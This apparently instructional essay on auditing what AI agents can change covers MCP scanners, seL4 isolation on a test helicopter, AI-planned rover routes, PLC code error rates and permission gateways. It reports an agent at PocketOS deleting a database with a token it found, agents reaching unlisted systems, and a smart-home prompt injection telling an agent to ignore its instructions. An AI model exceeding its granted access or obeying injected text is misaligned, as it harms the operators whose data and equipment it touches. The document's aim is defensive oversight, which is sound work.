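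The monitor found all nine vulnerable servers, but the test included no harmless ones, so a program that flagged everything would have done equally well. Five of the seven JavaScript servers also got the same score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to a deceptively similar name. The monitor may have been detecting activity that JavaScript servers have in common.

This matters less for an inventory than for a search for flaws, because the auditor wants to know that a server can start programs or write files whether or not that is a mistake. But a trial run shows only what the server does with the inputs it receives. A tool that deletes records after logging in to a real account may do nothing in a container that has no such account.

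### Reading configuration and searching for keys

Agent Audit starts from the functions a programmer has marked as tools. It traces the inputs within each one to see whether they can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command or changing a database. It gives each finding a confidence level, which starts at 0.90 inside a tool and 0.55 elsewhere, and hides findings below 0.30.

If the function checks the input first, the scanner multiplies the finding's confidence by 0.20. For a finding inside a tool, confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.18, and the finding is hidden from the results unless something else raises its confidence. This is reasonable when the check makes the input safe for a command line, but one of the accepted checks only confirms the input's type. An instruction to delete a database would pass a check for text, just as a customer's name would. An auditor should therefore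 read the hidden findings too.

A second part of the scanner reads MCP configuration files in nine formats. It flags servers that have overly broad access to files, come from unverified sources, or run without isolation or a login. It can also flag differences from an earlier recorded configuration, which helps in deciding when to reopen an inventory.

A third part looks for credentials, with more than 40 patterns for keys and tokens. To avoid reporting placeholders, it measures how random the characters are, using Shannon entropy:

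H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the string made up of character c. A placeholder such as "xxxxxxxx" has an entropy of 0, whereas a long random string of the digits 0–9 and letters a–f approaches 4 bits per character.

This part might have flagged the PocketOS token if someone had scanned the file that contained it, although one of the two flaws that Agent Audit missed in its own test was a credential in a documentation file. The scan could not have shown that the token allowed deletions, because the token's permissions are recorded at Railway. For each credential that a scan finds, the auditor has to check with the service what the credential allows, or try a deletion on a disposable volume.

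Agent Audit made 46 reports, of which 40 were correct (87% precision). Semgrep, a general-purpose code scanner, found 10 of the 42 flaws with no false alarms. The comparison favours Agent Audit because Zhang and colleagues built both the scanner and the test set, and because 10 of the flaws were in MCP configuration, where Semgrep found none. The paper's figures for a third scanner, Bandit, add up to 37 flaws instead of 42, so Bandit's detection rate of 29.7% isn't comparable with the others.

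Agent Audit doesn't follow data from one function into another. If a tool passes a file name to a helper function, and the helper uses it in a command, the scanner can miss the connection between the tool's input and the command.

### Following data from a request to a command

MCP-BiFlow is designed for such cases. It first works out which code runs for each tool, which can be difficult because many servers send every request through one general function. It then follows values through assignments, function calls and returned results. If F is everything that the caller's inputs can affect, and B is everything that can affect a sensitive operation such as running a command, the candidate paths lie in the overlap:

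candidates = F ∩ B

This is the same idea as keeping one list of what an AI system can reach and another of what can reach the safety PLC, but applied to values inside a program. MCP-BiFlow also works in the other direction, tracing untrusted outside content, such as a web page, into the result returned to the model. When it is unclear whether a check in the code makes an input safe, MCP-BiFlow uses a language model to decide.

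On the 32 known vulnerabilities, four other scanners found between 1 and 11. Identifying the code behind each tool accounts for part of the difference. When Hou and colleagues removed that step and repeated the search on public servers, the number of confirmed findings fell from 424 to 287. (These are individual findings, several of which can belong to one flaw.)

The search of public repositories better shows how much work a scan creates. Human reviewers rejected 216 of 549 groups of findings (39%) on a first pass. A stricter review to decide what to report to the servers' developers rejected 431 (79%). Hou and colleagues caution against treating the difference as a direct measure of precision, since some rejected cases may have been real but hard to prove. Auditors should still expect to discard many warnings. Of the 118 confirmed flaws, 111 let someone run code.

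MCP-BiFlow does not cover authorisation faults, the kind of fault involved in the PocketOS deletion. It also discards some paths that an auditor would want to keep. For example, it can drop a path if the request always goes to a fixed web address, because an attacker cannot redirect the request. It could therefore miss a tool that deletes volumes through Railway's address.

All three papers focus on security flaws and risky patterns, but a tool can have write access without being flawed, for example if it correctly deletes whatever the agent names. So an empty report from Agent Audit or MCP-BiFlow is not evidence that an agent can only read. mcp-sec-audit comes closest to listing the capabilities themselves, but its text search can miss some.

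### Why a tool's own description is weak evidence

One of the servers that Hou and colleagues examined, mcp-server-text-editor, offers a tool for viewing and editing files. Whoever supplies the path to the tool's "view" option can make the server run commands of their choice, even though the name suggests that the option only reads. If the path is a folder, the code inserts it into a command line to list the contents. The code checks only that the path is a full one, starting from the top of the file system, but a full path can still contain characters that the computer treats as the start of another command.

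The stated purpose of another server, search-solodit-mcp, is to fetch published reports about software vulnerabilities from a website, but its code executes the data the website returns as a program. Anyone who could alter that data could therefore run code on the server's machine.

This can happen without either programmer intending harm. The protocol does not ensure that a tool's code matches its description. Some descriptions may be deliberately misleading. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance of May 2026 from agencies in the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), warns that poor or misleading descriptions make agents choose tools unreliably, and that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

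Running the tools should avoid this problem, but even test programs may rely on descriptions. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner called SandScope that compares tools' declared capabilities with their observed behaviour. It recovered information on 1,127 tools, of which 886 (79%) declared capabilities that matter for security. To avoid damage, its targeted tests skip tools whose names or descriptions suggest deleting, writing or deploying, which are the tools an auditor of write access most needs to test.

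These tests would probably miss the dangerous command in the text editor. If the editor's description mentions writing or creating files, SandScope may skip the tool. Otherwise, under the rules Tan and colleagues give, SandScope would choose the first option, "view", and supply the path of a test file. The dangerous command runs only for folders, so the test would never run it.

An auditor can avoid both problems by running every tool, including the destructive ones, on a disposable copy of the system with copied data and test credentials. For each tool, the inventory should record both the description and what changed in the copy, so that readers can compare them.

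### Privilege in the May 2026 guidance

The May guidance advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. PocketOS could reasonably have thought it was following this advice, since it had given the agent a routine task in staging. The task was low-risk, but the agent could reach much more than the task required. To apply the advice, an organisation has to know what the agent can change before deciding whether the work is low-risk.

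In one of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs security patches has write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The same permissions might let it delete an auditor's evidence, so the organisation should store logs somewhere the agent cannot write.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also describe how permissions drift from what people intended. An organisation may check them only when it first deploys an agent, or leave an outdated list of allowed actions in force. Other agents may come to rely on the first one's output, so a fault in one affects several. Each permission in an inventory therefore needs a date and someone responsible for checking it again.

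Actions taken with stolen or shared keys look legitimate in the logs. At PocketOS, Railway's server treated the agent's request as it would have treated one from an engineer's script. Giving each agent its own identity, as CISA and its partners advised in December 2025, helps only while the agent uses that identity.

In 2026, agents under test also reached outside systems that nobody had listed as connected, so a list of granted permissions is only a lower bound on what an agent can change. To find more of what it can change, the auditor can log in with the agent's account, search every file the account can open for credentials, and try each credential on a test copy of the service that accepts it. If the copy carries out a deletion, the auditor adds an edge to the inventory, even if someone created the credential only to manage web domains.

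## Commands written by AI and run later: the Perseverance rover

The agent at PocketOS sent a live command, and the database was gone nine seconds later. An AI system can also write a file, such as a driving plan or a controller's program, for another machine to run later. This is indirect write access, and it gives people time to check the file before it runs. For example, NASA's Perseverance rover drove on Mars on 8 and 10 December 2025 along routes that Anthropic's model Claude had planned.

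Perseverance carries no people, so a bad route would endanger only the rover. But losing a machine this expensive would still count as catastrophic under the US Department of Defense's standard. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in sand and never got free.

### Two drives in December 2025

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the mission, reports in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) that the rover covered 210 metres on the first drive and 246 on the second. The model analysed slope data and images from a camera orbiting Mars. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints, which are fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Human planners normally do this work and usually place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart.

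Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own draft and revised it. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language. *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) describes these as the same commands that human drivers use. The rover therefore needed no new interface to accept them.

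JPL and Anthropic give different accounts of how much people contributed. JPL writes that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". Anthropic writes that engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. The two accounts are compatible if JPL means only the first draft. JPL also says that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, but Anthropic says Claude had not seen the ground-level images from the rover's cameras. Those images showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers split the route more precisely there.

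That small correction is the most useful detail in either account for an audit. The drivers improved the route because they had information the model lacked.

### Where people could have stopped a bad command

| Step | What it could have stopped |
|---|---|
| 1. Engineers give Claude images, slope data and driving experience | Nothing, as there is no command yet, though missing data can cause a bad one |
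| 2. Claude writes the waypoints and criticises its draft | Some slips, but the same model with the same images will tend to miss the same things |
| 3. A simulated copy of the rover runs the commands | Commands that don't work with the flight software, and hazards that the simulation includes |
| 4. Drivers review and edit the route | Errors that show up in ground-level images or that experience makes obvious |
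| 5. JPL transmits the commands | Anything, if someone decides not to send them |
| 6. The rover drives, and its AutoNav system steers around obstacles between waypoints | Collisions with obstacles it can see, but not a poor choice of route further ahead |

Once the rover is moving, people on Earth can do little. The second drive took two and a half hours, at an average of about 1.6 metres a minute. Anthropic puts the signal delay at about 20 minutes, so even engineers watching a live feed would have seen a problem 20 minutes late, and an order to stop would have taken another 20 minutes to arrive. The rover would have travelled about 65 metres in those 40 minutes.

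JPL calls the simulation in step 3 a digital twin, meaning a virtual replica of the rover. JPL's engineers used it to verify more than 500,000 telemetry variables, to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

The figure of 500,000 is the number of variables in the simulation, not the number of routes or kinds of terrain that JPL tried. Adding variables won't reveal a sand ripple that is missing from the simulated ground. Neither account explains where the simulated terrain came from. If it came from the same orbital images that Claude used, any feature missing from those images was missing from the simulation too.

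An auditor can test the simulation by giving it bad plans, such as a route across a known boulder field or a command that the flight software should refuse. The two successful drives are not evidence that it would catch a bad plan, since Claude's routes may have been good.

If drivers edit a route after it passes the simulation, JPL sends a file that wasn't tested. A simple safeguard is to check that the tested file and the file to be sent have the same hash, a short string that changes if any part of a file changes.

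### Code and settings as write paths

The same kind of interface exists wherever an AI system writes source code, PLC logic or settings that later run as safety-critical software. In the invented water-treatment plant, the coding assistant could reach the safety PLC through the repository and the engineering workstation. Even if the plant cancelled its subscription to the assistant, the PLC would still run whatever the assistant had written. The inventory therefore has to record AI-written logic already in service, as well as AI systems that are still connected.

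This arrangement has an advantage over putting a model in the control loop. Unlike a neural network, a PLC program that a network wrote has a readable logic diagram. Engineers can read the program, test it and search it for unwanted paths, as they would with a person's work. The program also stays the same between testing and use.

*Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025) describes two ways of generating code from a written description. Some researchers have the AI model write the code directly. Others have it first produce an intermediate design, for example in the modelling tool Simulink, so that engineers can verify it before any code is generated.

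Changes to settings are easier to overlook. Suppose an assistant changes the pressure at which an alarm sounds from 8 bar to 80 bar. The program is the same, so a review of code changes would find nothing, and old test results would still look valid. Engineers should repeat the tests whenever the settings file changes.

### How standards classify tools

Safety standards already cover tools that write or check software, because a faulty compiler can put an error into a correct program. Their requirements generally depend on what harm the tool could do and whether anyone would notice.

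For road vehicles, itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)* explains that the standard's rules apply to compilers and code generators as well as to modelling and test tools. Engineers rate two things:

- **Tool impact:** whether an error in the tool could put a safety-relevant fault into the product, or keep an existing fault from coming to light.
- **Tool error detection:** how likely it is that other steps in development would prevent or catch such an error.

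Together these give a tool confidence level, or TCL. According to Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?*, a tool is at TCL1 if it has no impact on safety or if the existing process is highly likely to catch its errors. A TCL1 tool doesn't need formal qualification, which means showing that a tool is trustworthy enough for its use. Tools at TCL2 and TCL3 have a medium or high risk of undetected errors and do need qualification.

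Aviation uses DO-330 alongside DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, explains that a tool needs qualification if it performs a task that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. The tool qualification level (TQL) depends on what the tool could do wrong and how critical the software is. Level A software is the most critical, and TQL-1 is the most demanding qualification level.

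| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error, because its output becomes part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when engineers rely on it to drop or reduce other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no such reduction | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

AdaCore, which makes programming tools, notes that one aim of DO-330 was to encourage its use outside aviation. A chemical plant could therefore use the same scheme.

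A language model that writes level A software would need qualification at TQL-1 if nobody verified its output, and it is hard to see how a model could qualify. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey about a program that checks software by mathematical proof, says that qualification requires, among other things, a document specifying the tool's intended behaviour and limits, and controls to ensure that developers use the qualified version. Nobody could test a specification such as "writes correct code on request". Many companies also use models on a vendor's servers, where the vendor may be able to replace the model without changing its name.

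The practical alternative is to verify everything the model writes. Trust in the output then depends largely on the checking tool, which itself needs qualification unless someone independently checks its results. According to the survey, a checker may need qualifying again after each release that changes its capabilities. The Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS) adds in an informational paper that tools used to develop or verify a TQL-1 to TQL-4 tool may also need qualification if nobody verifies their output.

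### A verified generator and a sampled one

Suppose a supplier uses a language model to write 200 small programs for a car's brakes, and 28 of them (14%) contain an error. The supplier designed a check without using the model, and this check catches 95% of faulty programs.

If engineers apply the check to all 200 programs, they should catch all but one or two of the 28 faulty ones. If they check only a random sample of 20, they should catch two or three, and about 25 will remain unless those findings prompt them to check the rest.

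| | Every program verified | 20 of 200 verified |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs left, on average | 1.4 | 25.3 |
| Could an error reach the brakes? | Yes | Yes |
| Chance of catching an error | High, if 95% counts as high | Low |
| ISO 26262 result | TCL1, no qualification | TCL3, qualification needed |
| DO-330 result for similar level A flight software | No qualification of the generator | TQL-1 |

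The model and its programs are identical in both columns, so the difference in classification comes entirely from the checking.

Sampling becomes less informative as the generator gets better. If only 4 of the 200 programs were faulty, a sample of 20 would contain none of them about 65% of the time. Seeing no faults, the engineers might reasonably conclude they could check even less.

The entry "if 95% counts as high" depends on a judgement. According to Design & Reuse, a trade publication, ISO 26262 gives no specific method for qualifying a tool, so ratings of low, medium and high are likely to be subjective. A supplier that wants to avoid qualification has a reason to rate its own checks generously. The auditor should ask for the measured detection rate behind the rating and the kinds of error used to measure it.

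### Error rates in AI-written PLC programs

The 14% in the example comes from an experiment in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, in which Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 301 programming tasks for PLCs. A PLC repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs. Each cycle is called a scan. The researchers ran each AI-written program beside a reference program with the same inputs and compared the outputs after every scan.

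Each model was tested with a direct request and three more elaborate workflows, which produced 9,632 programs in total. About 84% of the programs compiled, meaning they became runnable code without errors, but only 72% passed the full comparison. Of the 8,090 that compiled, 1,148 (14%) failed afterwards.

Better models mostly reduced the number of programs that didn't compile. With a direct request, GPT-5.5 produced programs that compiled 97% of the time but passed only 84% of the time. Across all eight models, direct requests produced passing programs 87% of the time when the reference program had 20 lines or fewer, but only 49% of the time when it had more than 80.

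Many of the errors were brief. In one program for a motion-activated light, the code ran a timer before giving it the latest sensor reading, so the light came on one scan late and then behaved normally. Chen and colleagues took 157 wrong programs from five of the models and measured how many a less frequent check would miss:

| When the outputs are checked | Wrong programs missed, out of 157 |
|---|---|
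| Every second scan | 11 (7%) |
| Every fifth scan | 34 (22%) |
| Every tenth scan | 47 (30%) |
| Last scan only | 98 (62%) |

All but the last of these policies also included the first and last scans of each test. An engineer can therefore test every program and still check only some of the scans. A relief valve that closes for two scans in the middle of a test would look normal in the last scan.

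These figures don't give an error rate for safety functions, because most of the tasks came from public collections of ordinary control code. The true error rate could be higher even for those tasks, since half of them were tested for 15 scans or fewer. But three of the 157 failures were only small numerical differences, and newer models may do better.

The experiment also covered automated checks meant to catch such errors. In the researchers' own method, CycleGen, a model writes tests from the requirement, then writes five versions of the program without seeing the tests. Another step uses compiler messages to repair versions that don't compile. CycleGen raised the pass rate from 75% to 83%, but choosing a version by its test results accounted for only 1.6 percentage points of that gain. In a smaller study of 138 usable test suites, only 75 fully agreed with the reference program, and the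 rest would have marked at least one correct output as wrong.

Another workflow, SemaPLC, has a built-in gate that checks whether a program is ready to deliver. In a reconstruction that used GPT-4o, the gate accepted 75 programs, six of which were wrong, and rejected 42 correct ones. For another 13 correct programs, it had no up-to-date verdict on the final version. An edit after simulation could cause the same problem for a rover.

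### Proof over every scan

Formal verification can cover every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs that someone tried. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) describes a tool that translates a PLC program into C, lets the inputs take arbitrary values, and tries to prove a stated property, such as "the drain valve is closed whenever the pressure is above 8 bar".

The tool uses a technique called k-induction, which has two parts:

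- **Base case:** P holds in each of the first k scans.
- **Induction step:** if P holds in any k scans in a row, it also holds in the next one.

If both are true, P holds in every scan, however long the PLC runs. Simpler tools check only a limited number of scans, so they can miss an error that appears only after a longer sequence of events.

The engineer still has to choose P, the property to prove. In one example from the PLC experiment, a program that should have shifted four stored bits by one position copied the new value into all four. Trying to prove that the program shifts the bits correctly would expose this error, but a proof of some other property would succeed and leave it in place. Chen and colleagues left formal proof out of the three workflows they adapted, partly because the published versions had no validated set of properties to match the tasks. The proof also applies only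 to the C translation, so engineers still need to test the program on the actual controller, whose manufacturer may use a different compiler.

Checking code against coding rules can catch risky constructions, but it is a weaker check because a program that follows every rule can still behave incorrectly, for example by turning on a light one scan late. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) used an automated tool to look for violations of MISRA C++, a set of rules for safer programming.

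### Whether the generator's opacity matters

One position is that nobody needs to understand the model if they verify everything it writes, because whether a program meets its specification doesn't depend on who wrote it. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) takes this view of its own checking tools, which it calls agnostic to the origin of the code. Its researchers first used the tools on code by human engineers. Later, in preliminary experiments, they put code from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o through a compiler, a formal proof tool and further automated checks. The aviation rule follows the same logic, since it requires a generator to be qualified only if nobody verifies its output.

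The opposing position is that the checks may repeat the generator's mistakes. Suppose the requirement is to open a relief valve "at 8 bar", and the model takes this to mean above 8. Its program leaves the valve closed at exactly 8. If the same model writes the tests, they will probably require a closed valve too, and the program will pass. A formal proof would also succeed if the model made the same mistake in the property to be proved. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem in CycleGen, which hides the tests from the model while it writes code. The model can still misread the requirement both times.

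They also planted small errors in reference programs, and the model-written tests caught 99 of 135 (73%). The tests would probably catch a smaller share of the model's own mistakes. The planted errors were mechanical edits, such as a changed comparison, so they were not especially likely to match the model's misunderstandings.

The first position is right about opacity only if the verification covers every safety requirement and those requirements are correct. A reviewer who relies on the model's summary of the code does not meet that standard, and neither does a second model that works from the same ambiguous sentence. The auditor should therefore ask where each check gets its information. Perseverance's drivers had ground-level images that Claude had not seen. For a PLC, an engineer could write the properties to verify from the hazard analysis before looking at the code, and a different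 engineer could write the tests.

Human review may also weaken over time. JPL's engineers estimate that Claude will halve the time it takes to plan a route, and Anthropic expects operators to spend less time on training. JPL hopes that such tools will eventually support drives of a kilometre or more with less work for operators. Drivers who rarely plan a route by hand may become worse at noticing a bad one. JPL could measure this by occasionally adding a flawed route to the ones drivers review and recording how often they catch it, with a safeguard to keep the flawed route from being sent to the rover.

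## Isolating an untrusted component: a research helicopter and permission gateways for agents

JPL's engineers had time to check Claude's route before the rover drove it, but nobody can review every message first when an AI system sends them to other software continuously. Engineers can instead confine the system to a few permitted channels. Some of the best evidence that confinement works on a real vehicle comes from a helicopter on which the untrusted component was ordinary camera software.

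### The attacks on the Little Bird

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself, although on test flights it carries a safety pilot who can override the automation. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used it in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which aimed to build vehicle software that resists hacking. The helicopter has two main computers. The mission computer communicates with the ground station and manages a video camera, and the flight computer flies the helicopter.

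The programme began by having a red team of professional testers attack the original software. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, report that the testers broke in within an hour. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by developers of the replacement software, the testers could then have crashed the helicopter or flown it anywhere they chose.

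The mission software was originally one large program running on Linux, so an intruder who got into any part of it could reach the rest. The article gives a simplified account of how Boeing's engineers changed this:

1. They ran the whole program inside a virtual machine, which is software that imitates a separate computer. Underneath it they put seL4, a small operating-system kernel. This step added no security, but it made the next one possible.
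2. They split the program into partitions, each in its own virtual machine, and connected them only where they needed to exchange data.
3. They rewrote the critical parts, such as communication with the ground station, as small programs that run directly on seL4. The camera software stayed on Linux in its own partition.
4. They assessed the whole system, using what they knew about each part and about the barriers between them.

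The final demonstration took place on 9 February 2017, according to Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017). During the flight, a compromised USB device injected a virus that tried to spread from the data-logging software to the rest of the mission computer. In a separate attack, hostile code in the camera software tried to change the helicopter's waypoints and send it into simulated forbidden airspace. Both attacks failed. DARPA reports that two test pilots were on board.

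The programme gave the testers full control of the camera partition, along with all the source code and documentation, so they did not have to break in. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, confirms that they installed their code in the partition that held the camera software, while the code for communicating with the flight computer was in the other. This was a good choice of test because it assumed that an attacker had already taken over the camera software and showed what they could do next.

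Two attacks in flight are a small sample, but the testers also attacked the software after each phase of the programme. They found no exploitable weakness in the re-engineered parts. They were slightly more cautious about the vehicles as a whole, which their final report described as resilient against "most forms of attack".

### What a reference monitor has to do

On the mission computer, seL4 acts as a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by one component to use something outside itself. A reference monitor has to meet three requirements:

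- **Always invoked:** no component can reach a protected resource without going through the monitor.
- **Tamper-proof:** the components it controls cannot change it or its rules.
- **Small enough to verify:** people can check all of it, not just a sample.

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code, whereas the original mission software had 87,000 lines of C++. It keeps its record of permissions in memory that no other program can write to.

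The written instruction at PocketOS fails the first requirement, because nothing on the delete command's route to Railway enforced it.

seL4 records permissions as capabilities. A capability combines a reference to one object, such as a block of memory, with a set of rights over it. A program can use an object only if it holds a capability for it, so engineers don't have to list everything the program must not do.

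### Separating memory, communication and time

Freedom from interference between the camera software and the flight software depends on separating three things.

The first is memory. Each component has its own range of addresses and cannot write outside it. Some devices write to memory without going through the processor, so engineers also need hardware that restricts which memory each device can reach.

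Communication between components also needs to be separated. One component can send a message to another only if it has a capability to send on a particular channel and the other has a capability to receive on it. The developers recommend keeping these channels as narrow as possible, because everything that crosses one is a potential write path.

Processor time is easier to overlook. A component stuck in a loop can use up the time another component is waiting for, without changing any of that component's data. seL4's developers calculated the longest time its own operations can take, but an auditor also needs a schedule showing that every safety function gets the processor when it needs it.

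On the Little Bird, flight control ran on a separate computer, so the camera software could not take processor time from it. The camera software might still have delayed a message on the mission computer, so Cofer and colleagues also specified what the aircraft must do when a message doesn't arrive. If the link to the ground fails, it switches to a predefined behaviour.

The flight computer ran a commercial operating system that nobody had formally verified. The team accepted this because the mission computer separated it from the outside world. That was reasonable, but it meant the flight software relied heavily on the barriers inside the mission computer.

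### What the integrity proof states

Researchers proved two relevant properties of seL4, using software to check each step of the proofs. Both properties refer to an access policy, P, which lists what each component may do to every other component.

The first property is authority confinement. If auth(A, t) is the authority that component A holds at time t, then

auth(A, t) ⊆ P(A) for every t

In other words, A can never acquire more authority than the policy gives it, however long the system runs.

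The second is integrity. Suppose A runs and the system moves from state s to state s′. For every piece of data x,

if x differs between s and s′ because of A, then P allows A to modify x

For example, suppose A's only right over another component is to send messages to B. A can then change its own data, B's message buffer and B's thread state, which includes whether B is still waiting for a message. A cannot change B's code or stored settings.

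Neither statement refers to what A contains. The proof covers anything A might do, including every request it could make to the kernel, so it holds whether A is well written or under an attacker's control. If engineers replaced the camera software with a neural network that looks for landing sites, the proof would apply unchanged, even after they retrained the network.

The kernel and the policy, not the network's weights, determine whether the network can change the mission manager's stored route. An auditor can therefore claim that it never does, a claim that circuit tracing could not support.

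### What the proof assumes

Every proof of this kind has conditions, and an auditor has to confirm that they hold for the system in service.

One condition is that the hardware behaves as the proof describes. A processor fault could let a component write where the kernel would have blocked it.

The configuration must also match the policy. A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and a single wrong capability could open a path that the policy forbids but the kernel correctly permits. The developers therefore generated the configuration from a description of the architecture and proved that the two matched. They also proved a precise model of the program that sets up the system at startup correct, but not the program's code.

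The proof also applies only to particular versions of seL4. In 2018 the complete set of proofs covered one processor type, ARMv7. Cofer and colleagues write that the original mission computer had an x86 processor. If Boeing kept that processor, the kernel that flew was closely related to the fully verified one, but not the same program. An auditor should compare the processor and kernel version in the machine with those in the proof, since a supplier could truthfully describe seL4 as verified whether or not they match.

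The proofs do not establish that the helicopter is secure. The article describes the connection between the proofs and the security analysis of the whole system as informal. The red team's attacks were a useful check on that connection.

### Harmful values on a permitted channel

The camera was useful only if its partition could send data to the rest of the mission computer. The developers acknowledge that an attacker who controlled the partition could still send incorrect data to the mission manager, the program in charge of the flight plan. The mission manager therefore checked the data before using it.

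seL4 could not have done this check. A message that gives the position of a flat field and one that gives the position of a lake are both permitted writes to the same buffer. Similarly, isolation could prevent the reactor's coolant model from changing the alarm temperature, but it would deliver a coolant setting of zero as readily as a sensible one.

Commands from the ground raise the same problem. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, even one that destroys the aircraft. This makes sense for a military commander, who might have a reason to destroy it. But if an AI planner used the ground station's login, any command it sent by mistake would also count as authorised.

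Isolation can therefore be necessary but not enough. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attack model for drones that threatens both the HACMS approach and runtime monitoring alone. Collins Aerospace (2025) has since begun integrating seL4 with mission software for autonomous aircraft, in a design that puts avoidance control in a separate module from the autonomous behaviours.

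### Capabilities for an agent's tools

A permission gateway applies the same idea to an agent. It sits between the agent and its tools and checks tool calls, just as seL4 checks access to memory. For tools that use the Model Context Protocol, the gateway can intercept each request before it reaches the server.

Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, define a capability for this purpose as

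c = (tool, parameters, scope, expiry, signature)

The scope is read, write or execute. The signature identifies who issued the capability, so an agent can't make its own. The gateway allows a call only if the agent has a capability for that tool, the parameters are within the permitted range, the operation is within the scope and the capability hasn't expired.

Suppose an agent at the water-treatment plant has a capability to set chlorine doses between 0.5 and 2 milligrams per litre for the next ten minutes. The gateway would refuse a dose of 5, a request to bypass an instrument, and a dose of 1 sent after eleven minutes. The token at PocketOS had no such restrictions.

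Parameter limits block only some harmful values. The gateway can reject a dose that is never safe, but it cannot check whether a dose of 1.9 is right for today's water.

Acharya and Gupta also propose rules about which tool may follow which. For example, an agent that has read a private file might lose the ability to send email. Such rules would not have protected the invented plant from its maintenance assistant, because the assistant made only one call.

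Nobody has built or tested this design. The claimed 91% coverage means it would, in theory, address 21 of the 23 kinds of attack on the researchers' own list. According to a survey they cite of about 177,000 tools, the share that can change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

### Mandatory access control and untrusted data

Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that users and programs cannot override, even for files they own. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents with a framework called SEAgent.

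The administrator gives each agent, tool and database a set of security labels. While the agents work, SEAgent keeps a graph of how information moves between them. Its rules apply to paths through the graph, and each rule can block an action, allow it or ask the user.

A smart home shows why paths matter. Guests can leave messages, and the owner's agent can read them and open the front door. A guest leaves a message telling the agent to ignore its instructions and open the door. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read. A gateway that checked each call separately would allow the agent to read the message and then open the door, since the owner may want both. A rule against any path from a guest's message to the door lock would block the call to open the door.

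To apply such a rule, the gateway has to track untrusted data. This is fairly simple between tools, because the gateway can label each result with its source. It is much harder inside a language model, which combines everything in its context. Acharya and Gupta describe detailed tracking through a model as intractable. A cautious gateway could treat everything the agent does after reading an untrusted message as untrusted, but then an agent that read one guest's message could not open the door for the owner until someone cleared its context.

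In Ji and colleagues' tests, none of the benchmark attacks succeeded against SEAgent, which completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier design that isolates each tool, had a task success rate up to 34% lower.

These results assume that the tools come from a trusted source and that an agent exceeds its authority only when an outsider's text prompts it to. An auditor should question both assumptions. Neither Crane nor Railway described an attacker in the PocketOS deletion, so a score of zero successful attacks doesn't indicate how often SEAgent would stop an agent that looks for a token on its own.

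### Taking permissions back

An agent may need a permission for only a few minutes of a long task. If the permission stays in force, the agent can use it later for something else. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests PORTICO, a gateway for coding agents that withdraws permissions when the reason for them ends.

A written contract for each task lists what the agent can use at the start, what else it may request, and when each permission ends. When PORTICO grants a request, it gives the agent a handle, a code that works only for a particular file and action. The handle stops working when a specified event occurs, such as a test passing. PORTICO runs that test itself and ignores any claim by the agent that it has finished.

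Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed all ten tasks. PORTICO blocked all ten of the agent's attempts to read a file again after its permission should have ended. It also blocked every attempt in six scripted cases where an old handle could be used to write to a file. The other version allowed all of these attempts. Because the versions differed only in whether they withdrew permissions, this is convincing evidence that withdrawal blocked the attempts.

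Another result is less informative. Across 85 runs, PORTICO allowed no forbidden actions, while a fixed list of permitted tools led to violations in 82% of runs. But the same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what counted as a violation. A gateway that correctly enforced a badly written contract would also have recorded no violations.

Agents completed fewer runs when permissions were withdrawn. On tasks that often needed temporary access, they completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 of 185 with the fixed list. In a smaller set of trials on real software projects, they completed 31 of 42 runs with withdrawal and all 42 without it.

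An agent that loses its permission halfway through opening and closing a series of valves could leave a plant in a dangerous state, whereas an unfinished edit to a program is usually just a nuisance. The auditor should therefore end the permission at each step of the sequence on a test system and record where the valves stop.
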